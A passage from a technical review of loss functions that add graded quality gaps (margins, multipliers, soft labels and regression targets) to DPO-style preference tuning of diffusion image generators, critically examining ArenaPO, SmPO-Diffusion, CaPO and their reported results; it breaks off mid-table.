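A quality gap can enter this loss as a margin subtracted from $v$, as a factor multiplying $v$, as a soft label that replaces a certain win, or as a target for $v$. Researchers have also tried versions of all four on language models, and the image methods are based heavily on that work.

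### Subtracting a margin

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, objected that the Bradley-Terry formula gives the probability of a preference but not its extent. They required the winner's implicit reward to exceed the loser's by a margin $m$:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(v-m),\qquad \frac{d\ell}{dv}=-\sigma(m-v)$$

The margin is a constant times an increasing function of the difference between the two answers' scores. The scores can come from a reward model or from human ratings. Setting the constant to zero gives ordinary DPO.

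The derivation treats each implicit reward as noisy. If the noise on both follows a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve), the difference between the two noisy rewards follows a logistic distribution centred on $v$. The probability that this difference is above zero is $\sigma(v)$, which is the Bradley-Terry formula. Amini and colleagues instead maximise the probability that it is above $m$, which is $\sigma(v-m)$. This probability always increases with $v$, so the loss has no minimum. If they had treated $m$ as the exact difference, they would have maximised the logistic density at $m$, and the loss would have been lowest at $v=m$.

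Li and colleagues use a margin in their method for images, ArenaPO. They estimate the gap $Q$ from which generators made the two images, multiply it by 0.001 and subtract it inside the scaled bracket:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma\Big(\beta T\,\omega(\lambda_t)\big(\delta_\theta(c,x_t^w,t)-\delta_\theta(c,x_t^l,t)-0.001\,Q\big)\Big)$$

On the scale of $v$, the margin is therefore $m=0.001\,\beta T\omega(\lambda_t)\,Q$. If the scaling factor $\beta T\omega(\lambda_t)$ is 2,000, an estimated gap of $Q=1$ becomes a margin of 2. The estimated gaps are always positive, so every pair gets a stronger push than in Diffusion-DPO at the same $v$.

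In Li and colleagues' formula, the margin only determines when the push starts to fade. At $v=m$ the push is still one half, and the loss does not penalise a model for going far beyond $m$. This is weaker than the effect they describe, in which the margin encourages the model to match the size of the preference gap.

Early in training, the size of the margin has a limited effect. The push at $v=0$ is $\sigma(m)$, which lies between 0.5 and 1 for any positive margin, so even a very large gap gets at most twice the weight of a tie. Margins of 4 and 8, for example, both give a push of nearly 1. These two pairs differ later in training, because $v$ has to rise 4 points higher on the pair with margin 8 before its push fades to the same level.

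A stronger push doesn't necessarily make the result worse. Amini and colleagues trained GPT2-Large, a small language model, to write positive film reviews, and compared runs by average reward and KL divergence from the starting model. With 5,000 or 10,000 training pairs, all the runs on the Pareto front (those that no other run beat on both measures) used the margin. With 7,500 pairs, 66% did. The margin therefore generally gave more reward for the same movement away from the starting model. However, the same sentiment classifier supplied both the training signal and the evaluation, so the test couldn't reveal over-optimisation.

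*Margin-Aware Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models without Reference* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced MaPO, which uses the word "margin" in a different sense. According to Li and colleagues, MaPO directly optimises the likelihood margin between the two images and needs no reference model. This margin is how strongly the model favours the winner, which training is meant to increase. The data contains only win/loss labels and MaPO uses no quality gap, so its results are not evidence about graded signals.

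### Multiplying by a factor

The multiplier comes from *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (Furuta et al., 2024). A soft label $p$ estimates the probability that people prefer the first of two answers. The paper orders each pair so that $p$ is at least 0.5. The estimate can be the share of raters who chose the first answer, or a figure calculated from a reward model's scores.

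The method replaces the probability of each answer with a weighted geometric average of both answers' probabilities. Let $a$ be the logarithm of the winner's probability under the tuned model divided by its probability under the reference model, and let $b$ be the same for the loser. After the replacement, the winner's term is $pa+(1-p)b$ and the loser's is $(1-p)a+pb$. Subtracting one from the other leaves

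$$(2p-1)(a-b)$$

This step treats the averages' normalising constants as fixed and ignores them. The whole construction then amounts to one factor $k=2p-1$ in front of $v$:

$$\ell=-\log\sigma(kv),\qquad \frac{d\ell}{dv}=-k\,\sigma(-kv)$$

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied this loss to image generators in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*. Their method, SmPO-Diffusion, also changes how training produces the noisy images. They calculate $p$ from the two images' PickScores and set the multiplier to $k=10(2p-1)$. A pair with $p=0.55$ has a multiplier of 1 and so the same loss as in Diffusion-DPO. The multiplier is 0.2 at $p=0.51$ and 4 at $p=0.7$.

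When the two options are about equally good, $k$ goes to zero, the gradient vanishes, and the loss approaches $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2$, or about 0.69. Both papers say incorrectly that the loss approaches zero. The mistake is harmless in training, since a constant doesn't move any parameters, but it matters to anyone reading a loss curve, because the loss on a dataset full of near ties will stay close to 0.69 however long training runs. The statement is true for Furuta and colleagues' squared-error variant, which multiplies the whole loss by $(2p-1)^2$.

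Because $v$ already contains $\beta$, multiplying it by $k$ gives each pair its own $\beta$. In DPO, a larger $\beta$ penalises departure from the reference model more heavily. A larger multiplier therefore strengthens the push early in training but weakens it later. With $k=4$, a clear win starts with a push of 2, which falls to about 0.00002 by $v=3$. With $k=0.2$, a near tie starts at 0.1 and still has a push of 0.07 at $v=3$. If training went on long enough, the near tie would end up with the larger difference in implicit reward, the reverse of what a graded signal should achieve.

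The shared role of $k$ and $\beta$ also complicates Lu and colleagues' parameter tests. They tried values from 2 to 20 for the constant 10, which they call a sensitivity factor, and separately tried values of $\beta$ from 1,000 to 5,000. They suggest that too high a sensitivity over-optimises the reward model, whereas too high a $\beta$ ties the model too closely to the reference. But the loss contains only the product of the two, so raising either one changes it in exactly the same way. The only other difference is the learning rate, which they set in inverse proportion to $\beta$. The tests can show which settings scored best, but they can't support opposite explanations for the same change in the loss.

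### Using a soft label

A more direct use of $p$ is to treat the label itself as uncertain. Conservative DPO, which Furuta and colleagues use as their main point of comparison, applies the binary loss in both directions and weights each by its probability:

$$\ell=-p\log\sigma(v)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-v),\qquad \frac{d\ell}{dv}=\sigma(v)-p$$

The push is $p-\sigma(v)$. It reaches zero when $\sigma(v)=p$, that is, at

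$$v=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and is negative beyond that point. This is the cross-entropy that applied when 70 of 100 people preferred one image and the best-fitting gap was 0.85. A soft label of 0.7 does for one pair what those 100 votes would do, provided that 0.7 is right.

Furuta and colleagues have two objections to the soft label, one of which concerns ties. At $p=0.5$ the soft-label loss pushes $v$ towards zero, which they consider an unnecessary update, whereas their multiplier ignores the pair. At the start of tuning this makes no difference, because $v$ is already zero. Later, training on other pairs may have made the model favour one of two equally good images, and only the soft label corrects that. Whether the correction is worthwhile depends on whether the tie is real or the reward model failed to detect a difference.

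Their other objection is that accurate labels can lead to a worse generator. In their artificial example, a model chooses among 100 actions whose true reward rises in a straight line. The 500,000 training examples cluster around two of the actions, one of them in a region of low reward. Conservative DPO fitted the preferences accurately, but its most likely action stayed in the low-reward region. Ordinary DPO and the geometric version put probability on the high-reward region.

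The example is weaker evidence against the soft label than it first appears. DPO's underlying objective balances reward against staying near the reference model, so a model that keeps much of its probability where the training data was dense may be striking the right balance. DPO and the geometric version move further from the dense data, which helps here because the true reward keeps rising in that direction. If the reward were an estimate that became unreliable far from the data, moving further would be over-optimisation. Furuta and colleagues also rely on the fact that language models often produce their single most likely answer, which makes the location of the highest peak very important. This part of the argument is weaker for image generators, which start from random noise and sample from the whole distribution.

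### Aiming at a target

The last form measures how far $v$ is from a target gap $g$ and squares the result:

$$\ell=(g-v)^2,\qquad \frac{d\ell}{dv}=2(v-g)$$

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar et al., 2024) introduced a loss of this kind for language models, called identity preference optimisation (IPO). Furuta and colleagues describe it as a response to the over-optimisation that the Bradley-Terry assumption causes in DPO. In the version that Lee and colleagues adapt to diffusion models, $g$ is 1 for every pair. IPO therefore has a stopping point but no graded preferences, so if it over-optimises less than DPO, information about quality gaps can't be the reason.

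A "conservative" version of IPO multiplies the target by $2p-1$, so a near tie has a target close to zero. Lee and colleagues' CaPO (calibrated preference optimisation) also varies the target. In CaPO, $g$ is the difference between the two images' estimated win rates against other images from the original model, so it lies between 0 and 1 when the better-scoring image is the winner.

Lee and colleagues credit the regression loss to two 2024 works. Deng and colleagues introduced proximal reward difference prediction for tuning diffusion models in *PRDP*, and Fisch and colleagues wrote *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. The loss treats the difference between the generator's implicit rewards as a prediction of the difference between two actual rewards.

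This prediction has a firmer basis than a margin or a multiplier. In the exact solution $p^*$ from which DPO is derived, the implicit rewards of any two images for the same prompt differ by as much as their real rewards. Squared error is lowest at this solution if $g$ is the difference in reward. The soft-label loss is also lowest there if $p$ is the Bradley-Terry probability $\sigma(r^w-r^l)$, because then $\log(p/(1-p))$ equals $r^w-r^l$. With a margin of the same size, the loss still pushes the two implicit rewards apart at that point, with a weight of one half. CaPO's target is the exact solution for a different reward, the estimated win rate.

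### The push on a single pair

The table shows the push from each loss at the start of training and after $v$ has reached 3. A negative number means that training narrows the difference again.

| Loss | Push | At $v=0$ | At $v=3$ | Push reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | $\sigma(-v)$ | 0.50 | 0.05 | no finite $v$ |
| Margin, $m=2$ | $\sigma(m-v)$ | 0.88 | 0.27 | no finite $v$ |
| Multiplier, $k=0.2$ | $k\,\sigma(-kv)$ | 0.10 | 0.07 | no finite $v$ |
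| Soft label, $p=0.7$ | $p-\sigma(v)$ | +0.20 | −0.25 | $v=0.85$ |
| Squared error, $g=0.5$ | $2(g-v)$ | +1.00 | −5.00 | $v=0.5$ |

The squared-error numbers depend on how $v$ is scaled and grow without limit as $v$ moves away from the target, so only their signs can be compared with those of the other losses.

On a single pair, then, the binary, margin and multiplier losses always fall as $v$ grows. This is also why the KL penalty in DPO's original objective gives less protection than its presence suggests. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model has to move to raise $v$ by one point, but whatever its value, no finite $v$ minimises the loss on a pair that the data records as a certain win, so the model can keep moving away from the reference for as long as training continues.

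A margin raises the pressure on $v$ throughout training, while a small multiplier only delays it. Suppose that the $v$ of one pair rises at a speed equal to its push. In the time that the binary loss takes to bring $v$ from 0 to 3, a margin of 2 brings it to 4.9, a multiplier of 0.2 brings it to 2.0, and a soft label of 0.7 brings it to 0.84, where it stays. If training runs for a little more than twice as long, the binary and multiplied pairs both reach about 3.8, and after that the multiplied pair has the higher $v$.

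When labels conflict across a dataset, even the binary loss can have a minimum at a finite $v$, but margins and multipliers move it. With votes split 70 to 30, the binary loss is lowest at $v=0.85$. A margin of 2 on every vote moves the minimum to about 2.3, and a multiplier of 0.2 on every vote moves it to 0.85 divided by 0.2, or about 4.2, so in both cases the model learns a stronger preference than the votes show.

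How much of this matters depends on how far training gets. Diffusion-DPO runs use very small learning rates and a limited number of steps, and if $v$ stays close to zero on most pairs, the middle column of numbers describes nearly the whole run. In that case a multiplier mainly decides which pairs count, a margin mainly increases the weight of every pair, and the stopping points hardly matter. The differences at $v=3$ become important in long runs, with large $\beta$ or with a few pairs repeated often. A model can also memorise labels under these conditions.

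### Limits of a stopping point

A soft label's stopping point is only as accurate as the probability that sets it. Suppose that 70% of people prefer the winner but the reward model estimates 95%. The soft label then stops the push at 2.9 instead of 0.85, so an overconfident reward model restores much of the pressure that the soft label should have removed. Tripling all of a reward model's scores would have much the same effect without changing their order.

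Lee and colleagues argue for training on estimated win rates instead of raw scores, partly because the size of raw scores is unreliable. The effect of an error in the gap depends on the loss. In the regression, a wrong gap sets the wrong target. In the margin loss, it changes how long the push lasts, and in the multiplier loss, it changes both the pair's initial weight and how quickly the push fades.

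The noise in diffusion training adds a complication. Each update uses one random time step and freshly drawn noise, so the value of $v$ for the same two images varies from one update to the next. The average squared error is

$$\mathbb E\big[(g-v)^2\big]=\big(g-\mathbb E[v]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(v)$$

The regression therefore penalises variance in $v$ as well as a wrong average. The variance penalty remains after the average has reached the target, and one way to reduce it is to stay closer to the reference model at every noise level. Some of the restraint in a method such as CaPO could come from this penalty, which doesn't depend on the grades.

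None of the four forms prevents the failure that Fu and colleagues observed, in which the model gets worse at denoising both images. A stopping point limits how far apart the two implicit rewards can move, but it doesn't control which image's reward changes.

### IPO and DPO on the same images

Lee and colleagues ran a comparison that separates the effect of a stopping point from that of grading. They generated 16 images with SDXL for each of 100,000 prompts and paired the best and worst images according to a reward model. They then tuned SDXL on those pairs with DPO, IPO or CaPO.

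The clearest test of over-optimisation used VILA, an aesthetic score, to choose the pairs. The off-target metric was VQAscore, the probability a vision-language model gives to "yes" when asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes. On the PartiPrompts set, the DPO model's images scored higher than the original model's 81.8% of the time on VILA but only 46.4% of the time on VQAscore, so the pictures became prettier but slightly less faithful to the prompt. With IPO, the figures were 76.1% and 48.5%.

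IPO did less damage off target but also gained less on target, and Lee and colleagues report that its gains were generally smaller than DPO's. A shorter or gentler DPO run might have produced a similar trade, which would mean that the stopping point only made training weaker. The result with VQAscore as the training signal is evidence against this explanation, because IPO's win rate by VQAscore was then 51.9%, compared with 50.6% for DPO. These differences are small. If the test covered all 1,632 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 1.2 percentage points.

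The choice of $\beta$ also makes the two losses more alike than their formulas suggest. For SDXL, Lee and colleagues tried values of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 for IPO, and 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 for DPO. At the middle values, IPO stops when the difference in implicit reward, before multiplication by $\beta$, reaches 0.001. At the same difference, DPO's $v$ is 3 and its push has fallen to about a tenth of its starting value. So although DPO never stops pushing, in practice its push may be only a weak one at the point where IPO stops.

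CaPO keeps IPO's squared error but replaces the fixed target of 1 with a graded target. Comparing CaPO with IPO on the same pairs therefore isolates the effect of grading better than comparing it with DPO, whose loss also has a different shape.

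## Gaps inferred from which models made the images

Margins, multipliers and targets need a number for the size of each preference. ArenaPO, by Li and colleagues, estimates this number without a reward model or further input from raters. Preference datasets usually record which generator made each image, and when a strong generator's image beats a weak generator's, the gap between the two images was probably large. ArenaPO uses this inference to set a margin for every pair before training starts.

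### Rating the generators

The ratings follow a system that the same group built to rank image generators by vote. *K-Sort Arena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a website where a visitor enters a prompt, sees images from four anonymous generators and ranks them. In a simulation with 50 generators, the system found the correct order after 716 comparisons, while Elo, the rating system used in chess, needed 11,692. The paper reports this as 16.3 times faster, but each ranking of four images contains six pairwise results, and counted in those the system is a little under three times faster.

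K-Sort Arena describes each generator's ability by a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. A large $s$ means that the ability is still uncertain. Because single images can turn out better or worse than their generator's average, the system also has a second spread, $b$, for the variation from one image to the next. After generator $w$ beats generator $l$, Bayes' rule changes the two means:

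$$\mu_w\leftarrow\mu_w+\frac{s_w^2}{c}V(t),\qquad \mu_l\leftarrow\mu_l-\frac{s_l^2}{c}V(t)$$

$$t=\frac{\mu_w-\mu_l}{c},\qquad c=\sqrt{s_w^2+s_l^2+b_w^2+b_l^2},\qquad V(t)=\frac{\phi(t)}{\Phi(t)}$$

Here $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi$ its cumulative form. The factor $V$ is 0.80 when the two generators had equal ratings. It is 0.29 if the winner was already ahead by $c$, and 1.53 if the winner was behind by $c$, so unexpected wins move the ratings most. Each match also reduces the uncertainty:

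$$s_w^2\leftarrow s_w^2\left(1-\frac{s_w^2}{c^2}\,V(t)\big(V(t)+t\big)\right)$$

Li and colleagues apply these updates to a training set by treating every labelled pair as a match between the two source generators. For Pick-a-Pic v2, they list 13 generators, with means from 24.08 for Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 27.99 for an early SDXL variant. For HPD v3, they list 15 entries, one of which is the collection of real photographs, with means from 14.91 for Glide, an early diffusion model, to 28.54 for the much newer Kolors.

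### From two ratings to a gap

ArenaPO next applies Thurstone's model, drawing each image's quality from its generator's ability distribution. Without the label, the difference between the two draws has mean $d=\mu_w-\mu_l$ and standard deviation $S=\sqrt{s_w^2+s_l^2}$. The label adds the information that the difference is above zero, so the estimate discards the part of the bell curve below zero and takes the average of the rest, which is the mean of a truncated normal distribution:

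$$Q=\frac{1}{\Phi(d/S)}\int_0^\infty \frac{x}{S}\,\phi\!\left(\frac{x-d}{S}\right)dx=d+S\,\frac{\phi(d/S)}{\Phi(d/S)}$$

The first term is the gap that the ratings alone predict. The second corrects it for the fact that the winner won.

Suppose an image from FLUX.1-dev ($\mu=28.21$, $s=0.80$) beats one from HunyuanDiT ($\mu=23.41$, $s=0.77$). Then $d=4.80$ and $S=1.11$. Zero lies more than four standard deviations below the mean, so the label rules out almost none of the distribution. The correction is less than 0.0001, which leaves the estimated gap at 4.80.

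Now suppose Stable Diffusion 1.4 ($\mu=22.97$, $s=0.83$) beats VQ-Diffusion ($\mu=26.59$, $s=0.82$). Here $d=-3.62$ and $S=1.17$, and only about 0.1% of the curve lies above zero. Most of that part is close to zero, so its average is small. Adding the correction of 3.94 to $d$ gives an estimated gap of 0.32.

A favourite's win therefore gets a large margin and an upset gets a small one. The small margin is somewhat reasonable even if the estimate is wrong, since an upset is more likely than an expected result to be a mistaken click. The loss limits the difference, because a margin can at most double a pair's gradient at the start of training.

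### One gap for thousands of pairs

The formula doesn't depend on the images themselves. With 13 generators there are 169 possible combinations of winner and loser, so the 851,293 pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 share at most 169 different gaps, or about 5,000 pairs per gap on average. Two pairs with the same winning and losing generators get the same margin, even if one was a near tie and the other was a choice between a good picture and a ruined one.

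When both images come from one generator, $d$ is zero and the formula reduces to $Q=1.13\,s$. With $s=0.77$, the usual value in Pick-a-Pic, every such pair gets a gap of about 0.87. Sampling settings do not affect this gap, although Kirstain and colleagues found that people clearly notice a change in the guidance scale.

The dataset contains some evidence about individual images, because the Pick-a-Pic application kept each winning image on the screen and paired it with new ones. An image that won four comparisons in a row is probably better than the average image from its generator, and an estimate could take this into account. But ArenaPO uses each win to update the generator's rating and keeps no record for the individual image.

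### Uncertainty about a generator and variation among its images

The gap formula also uses the wrong spread, $s$, which measures uncertainty about the generator's average ability. Images from one generator would still vary in quality if that average were known exactly, and K-Sort Arena has a separate spread, $b$, for this variation. The appendix to the ArenaPO paper includes $b$ in the rating updates, but the gap formula omits it.

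Because of this omission, the formula predicts that an image from Stable Diffusion 2.1 will beat one from the top SDXL variant only about once in 5,000 comparisons. That is hard to believe, given that expert annotators matched the users' choices in this dataset only 68% of the time.

Replacing $S$ with $c$ corrects the formula, but neither paper gives a value for $b$. K-Sort Arena draws on TrueSkill, a rating system for online games. By default, TrueSkill starts players at $\mu=25$ and $s=8.33$ and uses $b=4.17$. Ratings in the twenties suggest that the group kept these defaults. The table compares the gaps from ArenaPO's formula with gaps recalculated on that assumption.

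| Winner and loser | Difference in means | Gap without $b$ | Gap with $b=4.17$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev over HunyuanDiT | 4.80 | 4.80 | 7.00 |
| HunyuanDiT over SDXL | 1.86 | 1.97 | 5.52 |
| two images from one generator | 0 | 0.87 | 4.78 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 over VQ-Diffusion | −3.62 | 0.32 | 3.69 |

The correction enlarges all the gaps, but their ratios matter more than their sizes because the loss multiplies every gap by an adjustable constant. The largest gap in the table is 15 times the smallest in the published version, but only 1.9 times after the correction. On the same assumption, differences between generators account for only about 9% of the variance in image quality in Pick-a-Pic. Knowing which generators made two images therefore does little to predict the gap between them, and the margins become nearly uniform once the estimate allows for variation among images.

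The published values of $s$, the uncertainty in each rating, are also odd. Pick-a-Pic generators average about 131,000 matches each. With the default $b$, the update formula should reduce $s$ to about 0.02 after that many matches, yet every generator finishes at 0.77 or 0.78. *K-Sort Eval* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) prints a leaderboard from the voting site on which $s$ is between 0.65 and 0.78 after only about 600 pairwise results per generator, so the Pick-a-Pic ratings are no more certain despite having about 200 times as much data.

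A likely explanation is that TrueSkill normally adds a little uncertainty before each match, so that ratings can follow players whose skill changes. With its default settings, $s$ levels off at about 0.79. If ArenaPO's code does the same, $s$ comes from the software's settings and carries almost no information about the data. A generator's final rating would also depend mainly on its last few hundred matches.

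### A doubtful ranking

Kolors, FLUX.1-dev and Infinity are the top three in the HPD v3 ratings. They also rank near the top when Ma and colleagues score 11 generators with HPS v3. The ratings further down are harder to accept. SDXL has a mean of 21.55, below Stable Diffusion 1.1 at 22.80. VQ-Diffusion, another early system, has a mean of 26.59, above the real photographs (24.55) and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (23.01).

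HPS v3 was trained partly on the same comparisons but ranks the image models very differently. Its average score is 8.20 for SDXL and −0.24 for Stable Diffusion 2, whereas ArenaPO rates Stable Diffusion 2 above SDXL.

The choice of opponents may explain this. Ma and colleagues used SDXL on prompts from HPD v2, captions of photographs and prompts from a collection of Midjourney images, but they used VQ-Diffusion and the earliest Stable Diffusion versions only on the captions and the Midjourney prompts. If the older generators were mostly compared with each other, VQ-Diffusion could have earned a high rating by beating weak opponents. K-Sort Arena reduces this risk by choosing which generators to compare and giving each a similar number of matches, whereas ArenaPO is limited to the pairs already in the dataset. If recent matches dominate the ratings, the order of the pairs in the file could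 also affect them.

Mistakes in the ranking carry over into training. The formula assigns a gap of 0.23 when an SDXL image beats one from VQ-Diffusion, which it counts as an upset, and 5.04 when the VQ-Diffusion image wins. If SDXL is the better generator, the more doubtful labels get the larger gaps.

### Scores on both generators

Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL on each dataset, with the same number of steps, batch size and other settings as Diffusion-DPO. The table gives the main scores on the HPS v2 prompts, including those for Diffusion-SDPO, Fu and colleagues' method, which weakens the push away from the losing image.

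| Training data | Method | SD 1.5 HPS v2 | SD 1.5 ImageReward | SDXL HPS v2 | SDXL ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.2697 | −0.05 | 0.2900 | 0.90 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | Diffusion-DPO | 0.2743 | 0.17 | 0.2927 | 1.02 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | Diffusion-SDPO | 0.2827 | 0.62 | 0.2938 | 1.03 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2 | ArenaPO | 0.2842 | 0.69 | 0.2945 | 1.04 |
| HPD v3 | Diffusion-DPO | 0.2817 | 0.58 | 0.2941 | 1.02 |
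| HPD v3 | Diffusion-SDPO | 0.2851 | 0.66 | 0.2943 | 1.04 |
| HPD v3 | ArenaPO | 0.2882 | 0.70 | 0.2954 | 1.05 |

ArenaPO has the best value in every column for both datasets. It also leads on PickScore and CLIP in these tests, although other methods sometimes have a slightly higher aesthetic score. The differences are small on SDXL. When trained on Pick-a-Pic and tested on PartiPrompts, ArenaPO scores 1.067 on ImageReward, and Diffusion-DPO scores 1.064.

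The most striking result, the rise from 0.17 to 0.69 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, depends on a baseline that the researchers probably did not run themselves. They say they reran the competing methods on HPD v3, but do not say so for Pick-a-Pic. Their Pick-a-Pic figures for the untuned model, supervised fine-tuning, Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-SDPO match those Fu and colleagues published earlier to the last reported digit, on both generators. A new run with different random seeds would be unlikely to reproduce them all.

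On HPD v3, where the group ran both methods, Diffusion-DPO reached 0.58 and ArenaPO 0.70. ArenaPO's lead there is 0.11, about a fifth of its 0.52 lead over the copied Diffusion-DPO figure for Pick-a-Pic. The training data also changed, so this doesn't prove that the copied figure of 0.17 is too low. The HPD v3 lead is also hard to attribute to accurate gaps, given the ranking used to infer them.

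Supervised fine-tuning scored 0.66 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, close to ArenaPO's 0.69. Li and colleagues also combined ArenaPO with DSPO, a method by Zhu and colleagues that trains on binary labels with a loss closer to the pre-training loss. DSPO alone scored 0.65, and the combination scored 0.69, almost the same as ArenaPO alone. If the graded margins supplied information that binary methods lack, the combination should have improved more on ArenaPO's score. The two methods seem to reach much the same result in different ways.

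All these figures are automatic scores without error bars. The 79.0% win rate the paper reports over the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 is the average of the win rates from five automatic scores. No people compared the images in a controlled study.

### What a uniform margin achieves

An experiment in the same paper separates the grading from the margin. Li and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic again, replacing the estimated gaps with one fixed value for all pairs. These are the results on the HPS v2 prompts:

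| Gap used for the margin | PickScore | HPS v2 | CLIP | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (Diffusion-DPO) | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 0.3552 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 for every pair | 0.2147 | 0.2782 | 0.3580 | 0.37 |
| 1 for every pair | 0.2168 | 0.2830 | 0.3587 | 0.63 |
| 2 for every pair | 0.2174 | 0.2836 | 0.3602 | 0.64 |
| 3 for every pair | 0.2171 | 0.2833 | 0.3599 | 0.65 |
| 4 for every pair | 0.2158 | 0.2811 | 0.3587 | 0.57 |
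| estimated by ArenaPO | 0.2184 | 0.2842 | 0.3619 | 0.69 |

The paper describes the improvements from a uniform margin as limited, but in its own results they make up most of ArenaPO's gain over Diffusion-DPO. On ImageReward, ArenaPO gains 0.52 and a uniform gap of 3 gains 0.48, so about nine tenths of the improvement can be had without grading. Taking the best uniform value for each metric, the share is 94% on HPS v2, 81% on PickScore and 75% on CLIP. These shares assume that the copied Diffusion-DPO figure is a fair baseline. The table doesn't include a run of the group's own code with the margin set to zero, which would have shown whether it is.

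The remaining advantage may be real, since ArenaPO beats every uniform value on all five scores, but the runs with gaps of 3 and 4 leave some doubt. At the start of training, both margins bring the push close to its maximum of 1, and if the scaling factor in the loss is at least 1,000, the two pushes differ by no more than about 3%. Yet the runs' ImageReward scores differ by 0.07, more than the 0.04 that separates ArenaPO from the best uniform margin. Either the implicit rewards move far enough during training for the difference between the margins to matter, or the results vary by several hundredths from run to run. Repeating each run with other random seeds would show which explanation is right.

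A more direct test would be to shuffle ArenaPO's gaps among the pairs, which would keep the same mix of large and small gaps but remove any connection to the images. If the scores stayed the same, the gap estimates would have contributed nothing. Li and colleagues did not report this test.

### An automatic judge

To see the differences more clearly, the group also used K-Sort Eval, which replaces the voters on the K-Sort Arena site with the vision-language model GPT-4o. It starts from 500 human rankings, each of four images made from the same prompt. The new generator makes a fifth image from that prompt, and GPT-4o ranks all five, weighting aesthetics and faithfulness to the prompt equally. The less GPT-4o's order of the original four agrees with the human order, the less the result changes the new generator's rating. The procedure chooses informative comparisons and stops when $s$ falls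 below 0.75, usually after fewer than 90 images. The final score is $\mu-3s$.

| Training of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | K-Sort Eval score |
|---|---|
| none | 20.03 |
| uniform gap of 0.5 | 20.72 |
| uniform gap of 2 | 21.16 |
| uniform gap of 4 | 20.95 |
| ArenaPO | 21.63 |

This is the paper's best result for grading. ArenaPO gains 1.60 points over the untuned model, and the best uniform margin gains 1.13, or 71% as much. The table has no score for Diffusion-DPO, so we can't tell how much of the 1.13-point gain comes from the margin and how much from ordinary preference training. ArenaPO's lead of 0.47 is also smaller than the 0.75 uncertainty at which the procedure can stop.

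*K-Sort Eval* supports its benchmark by reporting automatic scores within 0.1 of the human-vote scores for five text-to-image generators. This agreement was easier to reach because the researchers kept only human rankings that closely matched the overall leaderboard, which removed most cases of a lower-ranked model beating a higher-ranked one. They also tuned two of the method's settings on FLUX.1-dev, one of the five generators, which made agreement easier too.

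The published formula for the uncertainty also contains an error. When GPT-4o's order is unrelated to the human order, the formula gives the old and new ratings equal weight and roughly halves the variance, even though GPT-4o's order adds no information. Under this formula, trusting the judge less should end the evaluation sooner, but in the reported tests less trust made it longer (110 images against 72). The code therefore presumably differs from the published formula, and the true uncertainty of a score is unclear.

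The leaderboard behind the benchmark ranks SDXL 32nd of 36 generators with a score of 18.85, below Stable Diffusion 1.5 (20.10) and SSD-1B, a smaller model distilled from SDXL. Playground v2.5 is 25th, although Ma and colleagues rank it third of 11 by HPS v3. A tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a score of 21.63 would rank well above SDXL, but few of the other scores would support that ranking.

### Training on ImageReward directly

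In the last comparison, which concerns over-optimisation, Li and colleagues added ImageReward to Diffusion-DPO as an explicit reward model and compared the result with ArenaPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They label the test prompts as Pick-a-Pic, but the figures in the other rows are the same as the paper's figures for the HPS v2 prompts.

| Training | PickScore | HPS v2 | Aesthetic | CLIP | ImageReward |
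|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2088 | 0.2697 | 5.49 | 0.3480 | −0.05 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.2131 | 0.2743 | 5.66 | 0.3552 | 0.17 |
| Diffusion-DPO with ImageReward | 0.2162 | 0.2682 | 5.57 | 0.3556 | 0.76 |
| ArenaPO | 0.2184 | 0.2842 | 5.86 | 0.3619 | 0.69 |

Tuning with the reward model raised that model's own score the most, to 0.76, but HPS v2 fell slightly below its value for the untuned model, as one would expect from over-optimisation. PickScore and CLIP improved a little over Diffusion-DPO, so the damage was not general. The paper does not explain how the reward entered the loss or how much weight it had, and it reports only one such run. A smaller weight or stopping earlier might have prevented the drop in HPS v2.

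ArenaPO's scores rise on all five metrics, none of which was used in its training. Its gaps are also fixed before training, so the generator can't find images that the estimate overrates, as it can when a reward model scores fresh images. The generator can still overfit the labelled pairs, and all five scores fell when the uniform gap rose from 3 to 4. For ArenaPO itself, the paper shows sample images that improve as training proceeds, but it gives no scores from runs longer than the standard 2,000 steps, where over-optimisation would be more likely to appear.

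## Weighting, selecting and ordering pairs by a reward model's scores

ArenaPO assigns the same gap to every pair that comes from the same winning and losing generators. A reward model scores individual images, so its scores can separate near ties from clear wins even when one generator made both images. Researchers have used these scores to set how much a pair counts in training, whether to include it, and when to introduce it. In most of these methods, the scores also determine which image is labelled the winner, so any improvement could come from those labels rather than from the gaps.

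### From PickScores to a multiplier

For SmPO-Diffusion, their version of the multiplier loss, Lu and colleagues score every image in Pick-a-Pic v2 with PickScore. In each pair they take the higher-scoring image as the winner, whatever the user chose. They then rescale all scores by the highest and lowest in the dataset and convert each pair of rescaled scores into a win probability:

$$r'=\frac{r-r_{\max}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}},\qquad p=\frac{e^{r'_w}}{e^{r'_w}+e^{r'_l}}=\sigma(r'_w-r'_l)$$

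The multiplier is $k=\gamma(2p-1)$, with the sensitivity factor $\gamma$ set to 10. Rescaled scores run from −1 to 0, so the gap between two scores cannot exceed 1. As a result, $p$ lies between 0.50 and $\sigma(1)=0.73$, and $k$ lies between 0 and 4.6.

| Gap as a share of the full range | Win probability $p$ | Multiplier $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
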